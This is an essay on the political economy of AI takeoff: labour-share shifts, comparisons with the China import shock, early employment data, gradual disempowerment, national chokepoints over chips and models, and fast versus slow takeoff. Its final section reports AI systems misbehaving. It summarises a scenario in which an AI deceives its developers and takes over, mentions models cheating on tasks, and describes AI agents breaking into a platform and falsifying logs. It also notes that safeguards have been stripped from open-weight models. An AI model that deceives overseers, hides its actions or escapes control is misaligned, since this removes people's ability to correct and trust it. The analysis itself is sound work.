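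When leading firms grow, income can move from workers to owners without any firm cutting wages. Suppose leading firms pay out 40 percent of what they produce as wages and ordinary firms pay out 70 percent. If the leaders' share of output rises from 20 to 40 percent, wages fall from 64 to 58 percent of total output. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that shifts of this kind explained most of the fall in labour's share of American income since the 1980s.

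So far, the heaviest users of AI have added staff. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study in which the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs examined more than 21,000 American firms. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. Perhaps these firms were growing anyway. Even if AI helped them, they may have taken customers from competitors that need more people for the same work. In that case, total employment in their industries would fall even as the heavy users hired.

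### What Chinese imports did to American towns

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson examined which parts of the United States lost jobs as Chinese exports grew. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets, areas in which most people both live and work, and calculated each area's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_j} \times \frac{\Delta M_j}{L_i}$$

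$\Delta M_j$ is the rise in American imports from China in industry $j$. $L_{ij}/L_j$ is the share of that industry's American workers in area $i$, and $L_i$ is the total number of workers in the area. If furniture imports rise by $10 billion and an area has 2 percent of the country's furniture workers, its share of the rise is $200 million. If the area has 100,000 workers in total, its exposure is $2,000 per worker.

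Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. To remove this effect, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict each industry's import growth.

For every extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade, the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The furniture area would lose about 1.2 points. Average wages fell too, few people moved away, and spending on disability and other benefits rose. By this comparison, Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) added the effects on suppliers and local businesses, and put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million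 jobs between 1999 and 2011.

These losses are small for a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and cheaper goods helped households everywhere. But the losses hit the same places year after year. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues report that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services and went mostly to young adults and immigrants, and few former factory workers moved into them.

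Voters also reacted. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi found that areas exposed to Chinese import competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Mostly white areas turned to conservative Republicans, while areas with non-white majorities tended to elect liberal Democrats. The same economists estimated that Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. That estimate holds everything else fixed, and the race was so close that many other factors could have been just as important. But Colantone and Stanig found a similar pattern in Britain, where regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union (*Global Competition and Brexit*, 2018).

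The effect reached trade policy through both legislators and the president. *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) found that members of Congress from exposed districts voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change their votes on other subjects. In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised average tariffs on Chinese goods from about 3 to about 20 percent. It also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019. Trump had favoured tariffs since the 1980s, and American complaints about the court were partly legal, so the lost factory jobs were only one of several causes.

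*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) found that the tariffs had no clear effect on employment in the protected industries, and that retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mostly in farming. Voters in the protected areas still moved towards the Republicans. A government can therefore gain support from a foreign policy that does its supporters no economic good, so it has little reason to drop the policy when it fails.

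### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chinese competition hit towns that specialised in goods such as furniture and textiles, whereas every large city has office work, usually alongside many other employers. So a graduate who cannot find a programming job in Chicago has more alternatives than a furniture worker in a one-industry town. The political effect may also be weaker, because angry voters spread across safe urban districts swing fewer elections than those concentrated in a few closely contested states.

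Office workers may be better at defending their jobs than American dockworkers, who stopped plans to automate ports even though other countries have automated theirs and the gains would have been large. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, expects AI to threaten people who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. If such groups slow the use of AI in a leading country, they protect their members but may also give an advantage to a rival that adopts it faster. Faster adoption could matter more than building the best model, according to Ding's account of how great powers rise.

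Imports also gave American voters a foreign country to blame and goods to tax at the border. Americans who lose work to AI will usually lose it to an American product, so they are likely to demand domestic measures such as taxes on AI companies, limits on data centres or protection for certain jobs. In Europe, India or Brazil, the supplier is often foreign, and the same demands turn into a trade dispute. When France taxed the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, the United States threatened tariffs on French champagne and cheese.

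Competition from China also levelled off after about 2010, but competition from AI may not. Each model improvement can put new occupations at risk, including ones that displaced workers have just retrained for. If places adjust mainly as one generation replaces another, even a takeoff of ten or twenty years is too short for them to finish adjusting before the next wave of losses.

### Young workers and the first signs in the data

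The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent.

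Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment grew even in the most exposed occupations. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and much less where they use it to help them work.

The estimate is uncertain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 to 9 percent. They note that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. The gap is also much smaller in national data, which is a more serious problem. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey,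 where the margin of error includes zero.

Remote work might explain the decline instead. It makes beginners harder to supervise and train, and it affects much the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used records of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

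The timing favours their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hires began falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll data, AI was still associated with a decline after they accounted for remote work. One team defines juniors by age and the other by job history, and neither can show which data are better. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025.

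European evidence is just as divided. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 percent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Hiring slowed after 2022, but by similar proportions for people under 30 and those aged 30 to 49. In 2025, 30.3 percent of young people who found new jobs entered occupations that use AI heavily, up from 27.7 percent in 2019.

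Unemployment figures also show little sign of an AI shock. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years among young Americans both with and without degrees. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen mostly among graduates, who are far more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler describe a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

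Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations. If AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to at most about 1.2 percent of employment in the sample. The China shock eliminated between 1.5 and 2 percent of American jobs over twelve years. On the most pessimistic reading, then, the AI shock would be somewhat smaller than the China shock but would have happened in less than a third of the time. An estimate based on the national survey data would be far smaller.

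People can react politically to job losses before economists agree on the cause. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that what the public blames for job losses matters more than what caused them. Graduates who can't find work and blame AI may demand restrictions on it, even if the real cause is that managers work from home.

### When a government needs its people less

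Lost jobs could also make governments less attentive to their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their societies without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by AI systems. Firms, governments and cultural institutions would replace people with cheaper and better machines one role at a time, and would then have less reason to serve human interests.

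States serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Governments that needed a skilled workforce or a motivated army had a reason to build schools and grant political rights. If AI did most of the work, administration and policing, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, and protest would be much less effective.

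Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, so it collects 24, three-quarters of it from wages. If AI then doubles output to 200 while wages stay at 60, profits rise to 140. Revenue grows to 39, and only 46 percent of it comes from wages. The government is now richer and depends much less on people's work, even though nobody is poorer and no tax rate has changed.

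A state could use the extra revenue to support people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. They compare such governments to rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other resources and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

The history of oil only partly supports this comparison. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that those countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and serve in their armed forces, so they cannot show what would happen if that need disappeared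 as well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, objects that these paths still require misaligned AI, which does not do what people want, and argues that they are much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. The dispute matters less for relations between states, because a small ruling group could use perfectly obedient AI to stop depending on the rest of its population.

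Jedlička doubts that the process would be smooth. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to restrict the use of AI. The machine-breakers failed, so resistance may only delay the outcome. But Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this could change how governments develop and use it.

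He also disputes the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because AI would spread through different institutions at different speeds. The European Union protects workers more strongly and might absorb job losses with less conflict. China's Communist Party can control the use of AI and public discussion of it, while the United States relies more on voluntary rules and its technology companies have more influence over politics. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push all states the same way, since a country that kept people in charge of its army and economy might fall behind. That pressure is real but often weak, as European countries have kept more generous welfare states than the United States for decades without losing their independence.

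Divergence between states makes a single worldwide loss of human control less likely, but it could worsen relations between them. A government that still answers to its voters may find it hard to trust a government that no longer needs its voters, yet would have to bargain with it over weapons, trade and AI.

### How domestic strain would reach other countries

The most likely effect abroad is that governments will cooperate less. The tariffs of 2018 came seventeen years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and an incremental takeoff could be slow enough for a similar reaction to develop while AI was still spreading. Governments might block foreign AI services, restrict migration or spend less on allies. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 damaged the rules of world trade, but trade kept growing, so a shock of that size would probably strain the global order rather than break it.

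War is a less likely result. Leaders have sometimes started conflicts to distract from trouble at home, as Argentina's military government appears to have done when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. But political scientists have found only mixed evidence that this happens regularly, and a government with an angry population may prefer to avoid the casualties and taxes that war brings. Automation could weaken that restraint if machines did most of the fighting and AI profits paid for it, but this would require far more automation than any country has today.

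Domestic strain may do more harm by spoiling decisions that governments would otherwise get right. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects years to pass between the wide use of human-level AI and superintelligence. In those years governments would have to decide how to develop the most powerful systems, and perhaps negotiate limits with rivals, while facing mass job losses, nervous neighbours and technology that their officials barely understood. A president who needed the votes of displaced workers, for example, might find it easier to denounce a rival state than to sign an agreement with it. States could therefore plausibly waste the extra time that a gradual takeoff gives them.

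Upheaval can also produce good policy, but the outcome depends heavily on institutions. During the Great Depression, unemployment reached about 25 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Germany. The American government created unemployment insurance and public pensions. In Germany, the Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and started a world war in 1939. Unemployment was not the only cause, as Germany's defeat in 1918 and its weak constitution also mattered. Current employment data show no job losses near that scale, and a gradual takeoff would give governments time to cushion them. But if such losses did occur, one great power's failure to cope could bring down the global order even if most countries coped well.

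## How control over chips and models gives some states and firms leverage over others

A country that rents its AI from abroad can be vulnerable to another country's decisions, even if its politics are calm and its economy is growing. A few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, can deny AI to everyone else. Several of them did so in 2026, mostly to prevent misuse, and firms and researchers in some of the United States' closest allies lost access to models they had been using.

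### How dependence turns into power

Many scholars have argued that trade restrains states, because each side can hurt the other by stopping it. Farrell and Newman (2019) reply in *Weaponised interdependence* that this argument overlooks the shape of modern economic networks. For example, a new bank joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes it more useful to the next bank. After enough of these choices, most traffic runs through a few hubs. A bank that dislikes a hub can't easily leave unless many others leave with it.

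Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

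A government also needs laws and agencies that let it command the hub. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions to require them to cut off other states, so it had the panopticon effect over the internet without the chokepoint effect. The theory also does not apply to commodities that have many sellers and need no shared network, because a buyer who loses one seller can go to another.

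A company that runs an AI model in its own data centre can see what customers ask and can close their accounts. How much power this gives the company depends on how easily customers can find a substitute.

### Who can cut off whom

| Step | Main suppliers | Who can cut off whom | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The Dutch government can deny machines to chipmakers, and the United States can press it to do so | Probably many years |
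| Chips | Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and South Korean firms lead in the memory they need | The United States can deny them to most countries, and Taiwan or South Korea could stop production for everyone | Years |
| Data centres | Mostly large American cloud companies | The owner can drop a customer, and the host government can close the site | Several years in Europe, where approval alone takes about four |
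| Models | A few American and Chinese developers | The developer or its government can exclude a person, a firm or a whole country | Days to months for ordinary work |
| Products built on models | Many software firms | The developer can withdraw its model from the firm that sells the product | Days to months, if other developers will sell |

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The laser in one of these machines has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues, and Nikon and Canon both spent billions trying to develop a rival machine and failed. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of the machines to China, which has considerably slowed Chinese chipmaking.

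The United States can influence the Dutch company ASML partly because ASML relies on American technology and staff. The US government also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, under its Foreign Direct Product Rule. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the US government can use the rule to bar a Taiwanese factory from making chips for a Chinese customer, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

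The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. But in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Little of the trade seems to have returned. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

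American policy is not the only limit on Chinese purchases of American chips. In 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington allowed. A buyer that expects a supplier to cut it off has reason to avoid depending on that supplier, even if that leaves it with less computing power.

Chip restrictions do China considerable harm. Negele and colleagues cite reports that Huawei made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese firms had imported roughly a million American ones the year before. But SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, now makes fairly advanced chips by running older machines over the same layer several times, and it has begun testing a Chinese-built machine. In Sytsma's simulations, denying hardware often slows a lead built on hardware, but the simulations don't include the possibility that the target responds by building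 its own industry.

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them. Within weeks, it agreed to suspend those controls in a truce with the United States, which agreed to suspend some of its own export restrictions. So the older theory of mutual restraint still partly holds between countries that each control something the other needs.

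### Who could use the best models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Britain's AI Security Institute was also able to test it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico about the model, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

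At this point a private company, Anthropic, was deciding which governments could examine a possible threat to their own networks. According to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, the White House soon rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations. French ministers demanded access for European banks and companies, and the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco.

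Around the start of June, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the two sides were still negotiating how much of European systems Anthropic could see while the EU used the model. This is a small-scale example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. An agency that uses a foreign company's model to look for its own weaknesses may reveal them to the company, and perhaps to the company's government.

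Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public, which was the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order gave no details.

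National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading AI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that about 200 organisations already had access to the older Mythos Preview, and that some kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. ENISA was not one of the organisations that kept access.

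Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to some American organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026)). According to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. The British institute had tested the first version about five months earlier.

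European politicians with very different views reacted similarly. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, who warned that others could disconnect a dependent nation overnight. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and called for Dutch models. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off. Britain's early access to Mythos had not protected ordinary British users.

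The June order showed that the United States has the legal means to use AI as a chokepoint, which it lacked for the internet in 2019. Courts could still limit those means, since a lawsuit had challenged the order by 24 June (Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*). The order was not an act of coercion, because Washington demanded nothing from the governments whose citizens lost access. It also interrupted service for American customers and kept some of Anthropic's engineers from their work. A government that wanted concessions would probably choose a less visible measure that did less harm at home, such as making one country wait six months for each new model.

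Other developers also restricted their strongest systems. In September OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of that month.

Firms can use the same power against each other. In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, because SpaceX had bought the company. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice in June.

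Cursor already let its users choose between models from several developers, so it could survive losing one. Losing access would do more harm to a firm that had built its product around a single model, particularly if that model's developer sold a competing product. The case also shows that a customer can lose access without doing anything wrong, because its owner or government has become a rival of the supplier.

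### Makers and takers of AGI

Negele and colleagues, writing before the events of 2026, warned of a world divided into "AGI-makers" and "AGI-takers". Makers would decide who could use their systems and on what terms, and so could affect how fast other economies grew. Takers would depend on foreign systems for growth, which would weaken their bargaining power.

In an incremental takeoff, a country that uses foreign AI models would probably grow more dependent on them every year, as its firms and ministries rebuilt their work around those models. The supplier might never have to cut off access to have leverage. For example, a finance minister who knows that half the country's tax offices rely on a foreign model may hesitate to tax the company that supplies it.

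But dependence does not always lead to obedience. Europe has relied on American cloud services and payment cards for years, yet it still fines American technology companies.

Europe would start from a weak position. Negele and colleagues put its share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 percent and found its best models 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They recommend that the European Commission first order a study of about six months, because a wrong decision at this scale could waste hundreds of billions of euros. Among other things, the study would sort uses of AI by how much control they require. Armies, intelligence services and critical infrastructure probably need systems under full European control, while less sensitive users could rent foreign systems under firm guarantees.

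In an extreme case, Europe could use ASML as leverage by delaying deliveries of its machines or refusing to maintain those already in TSMC's factories. This could stop American companies from getting chips, but it might also violate American export rules. Europe relies on the United States for security, energy and cloud services, so the threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would do Europe so much damage.

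The EU's single market, with about 17 percent of world output, is easier to use as leverage. The EU has attached conditions to market access before, such as when it required Switzerland to accept the free movement of people in return for partial entry. It could similarly require AI companies to guarantee access to their best models, although a company's government might not allow it. Member states are also slow to act together, because export controls remain mostly national and many decisions on foreign policy and tax require unanimity.

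After the June order, European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own AI or negotiate access to foreign models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models and chips like the one that created the European aircraft manufacturer. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with models such as Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investments in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

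The finances support Röttger's view, at least in the short run. Mistral, the French company that many politicians hope will become Europe's champion, was reportedly seeking €3 billion from investors (24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*), while the largest American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But a contract can't replace a model that a foreign government has switched off, so Europe may need its own model for its most sensitive work, even if that model is never the best.

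In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes a coalition of middle powers. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has memory chips, Japan has other chipmaking equipment, and Canada, France and Norway have plenty of energy. Each of these gives little leverage alone, because the United States could outlast one country or find a way around it. Washington could also offer one member a better deal to leave, which is a common problem for coalitions.

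Dada also wants Europe to raise its share of AI computing to 20 percent within five years, partly by hosting American data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. If the world's capacity doubled every year, Europe would need 128 times its current capacity to reach that share. The software in the American data centres would remain under American control, though European governments would have authority over the buildings and chips.

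### What weakens a supplier's hold

A supplier's leverage over a country depends on how much the country would lose if it were cut off and had to use the next-best alternative, not on the total value of AI to the country. Suppose a country would produce 100 without AI and produces 110 with it. If its supplier cuts it off and the next-best supplier provides nine-tenths of the benefit, the country loses 1. If all American suppliers withdraw at once and the best open-weight model provides seven-tenths of the benefit, it loses 3. It loses all 10 only if it also lacks the hardware to run that model.

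If one developer withholds its model from a state, competition between developers keeps the loss small as long as their governments don't intervene. OpenAI had already been working with the EU on cyber defence for a month while Anthropic was still negotiating with it, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. But both companies are American, so a single order from Washington could stop both from working with the EU.

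Open-weight models offer more protection, since nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded, and the best ones have been only months behind the leading closed models. But most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new versions. According to The Decoder, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that Europe needs several providers of its own for this reason. Renting a Chinese model from a Chinese data centre would only shift dependence from one foreign government to another.

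For cyber defence, a model a few months behind may be much less than seven-tenths as useful. If an attacker's model finds a flaw that the defender's model misses, the defender is still vulnerable to it, even if the two models perform about equally well on everything else.

National computing projects give a country hardware to run these models on. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 500,000 advanced chips in total by 2027 or 2028. Negele and colleagues note that OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The chips will mostly have to come from Nvidia, so the projects move Europe's dependence to an earlier step in the supply chain.

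Owning chips still protects a country better than renting access to a model, because installed chips keep working after an embargo begins, while a provider can cut off a rented model within hours. This protection weakens as others add computing capacity. If world capacity doubles every year, a country that can't add any will have an eighth of its original share after three years.

Suppliers also depend on their customers. Negele and colleagues cite projections that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If a developer earned half its revenue abroad and its government stopped those sales, domestic customers would have to cover twice as much of the cost, or the developer would have to build a cheaper model. Companies therefore lobby against export bans, as Nvidia has done. The need for foreign revenue may do less to restrain governments from imposing bans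 if they come to see AI as mainly a military asset, or pay for its development themselves.

The United States has already considered strict limits on allies. A Biden administration framework, which the Trump administration revoked, would have capped chip exports to 18 EU countries and controlled where companies could send the trained parameters of their closed models.

### Less misuse, more rivalry

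Rationing access makes most sense when a model can find security flaws faster than people can repair them. Each additional user gives attackers another chance to steal access. If each organisation had a one-in-1,000 chance each month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 5 percent a month with 50 organisations and 18 percent with 200. If the first users maintain widely used software, their repairs also protect people who never had the model, as long as those people install the updates.

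*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes what could happen without such limits. In one scenario, an American company publishes a powerful open-weight model with safeguards, and outsiders remove them within months. Criminals then attack shops, logistics firms and local governments, and no one can withdraw the model. Each step is plausible, since people have already stripped the safeguards from weaker open-weight models.

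Those left out can argue that rationing may make them less safe than before. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and Epoch's test with Firefox showed that an open-weight model can turn such repairs into working attacks. A bank without access to the best model can't use it to find its own flaws first, as banks with access can. It has to use weaker tools against the same attackers and trust a foreign company's judgement about who deserves protection. Regulators without access can't judge how serious the danger is.

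Exclusion also encourages states to build what they can't buy. If ten countries develop models as capable as Mythos, ten governments will have to keep them secure, and some will do it badly. Exclusion can also remove a reason for a rival such as China to show restraint. A country that relies on chips from Taiwan or models from American data centres would hurt itself by attacking or sabotaging them, but it has less to lose once it is cut off.

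For a model that can break into widely used software, delaying other countries' access by some months is probably worth the resentment it causes, because defenders can use that time and most excluded countries can't build a substitute so quickly. The argument is much weaker for long bans, or for models used mainly for ordinary work. How governments ration access also matters. The June order excluded people by nationality and gave no public reasons, so even an ally could not tell how to qualify. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, objected that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". If Washington had published a security standard that any friendly government's agency could meet, it could have kept most of the protection and given its allies less reason to look for other suppliers.

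## Whether a slower takeoff is safer for the world than a sudden one

The main reason to prefer a gradual takeoff is that it gives governments years to notice and correct mistakes. But during those years, more countries can acquire dangerous AI, and all of them have longer to fear one another. The balance between these effects depends heavily on whether governments use the time.

### What goes wrong in a sudden takeoff

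Bostrom's reason for expecting a single winner depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading laboratory's head start. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of the next laboratory. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence before its rival reaches human level. If it lasts five years, both laboratories are in the transition for most of that time, and others probably join them. The first case could produce what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top.

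A singleton would have no serious rivals, so arms races would end, but everyone else would lose their independence. Bostrom thought the outcome could be good or terrible, depending on the singleton's goals, and one of his main worries was that people might not control the AI behind it. An AI system that people can still switch off has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of what it will do once it is powerful. In a fast takeoff, it could become powerful between one safety review and the next.

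*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines how this might happen. A fictional American company speeds up its research by using each AI model to help build the next, and China steals one of the models. In the autumn of 2027, the company's researchers find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, but they fear that China will catch up if they stop. A small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

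The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The American and Chinese AI systems then arrange a sham peace agreement, and by 2030 they have killed nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company goes back to a safer design and people stay in control, although only a handful hold real power.

In the story, Washington and Beijing consider attacking each other's AI programmes, but neither ending includes a war between them. Countries have little time to become dependent on foreign AI, and job losses don't stretch over decades. Instead, almost everything depends on one decision that a few people make within weeks.

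In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, finds the *AI 2027* scenario more realistic than stories in which one system suddenly escapes, but he thinks it has become less likely. Today's models sometimes cheat or break obvious rules to finish a task, but they generally don't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak expects developers to see warning signs if that changes. A takeoff lasting several years would give them a better chance of seeing those signs than one lasting several weeks.

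A sudden takeoff could also have more than one winner. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe an Ottawa workshop where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered possible futures. In one, "hyperpower", a single actor controls superintelligence and the main danger is global tyranny. In another, "hypercompetition", two or more actors each control a superintelligence and the main danger is an extremely fast war between them. The best open-weight models have recently been months behind the leading models, so a takeoff that lasted most of a year could plausibly lead to hypercompetition.

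### What people could do with more time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. They argue that its effects will take decades, as electricity's did, and expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. When adoption is slow, a hospital that tries an unreliable system can find the fault while few other hospitals use it.

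Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A system gains power when people give it control over something, and a business that gives up control too early will usually lose money and take control back. They therefore prefer resilience to keeping AI in the hands of a few companies, because everyone would be exposed to a mistake those companies made. Resilience includes giving defenders good tools and preparing to recover from accidents.

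Their argument has two gaps that matter for relations between states. They leave out military AI, although it could affect the balance of power more directly than any other use. Also, an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic was in this kind of internal work, where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

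More time also allows small accidents to happen before large ones. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Investigators could study the break-in, and governments could ask what would have happened with a stronger system. In a sudden takeoff, the first such accident might involve a system nobody could stop.

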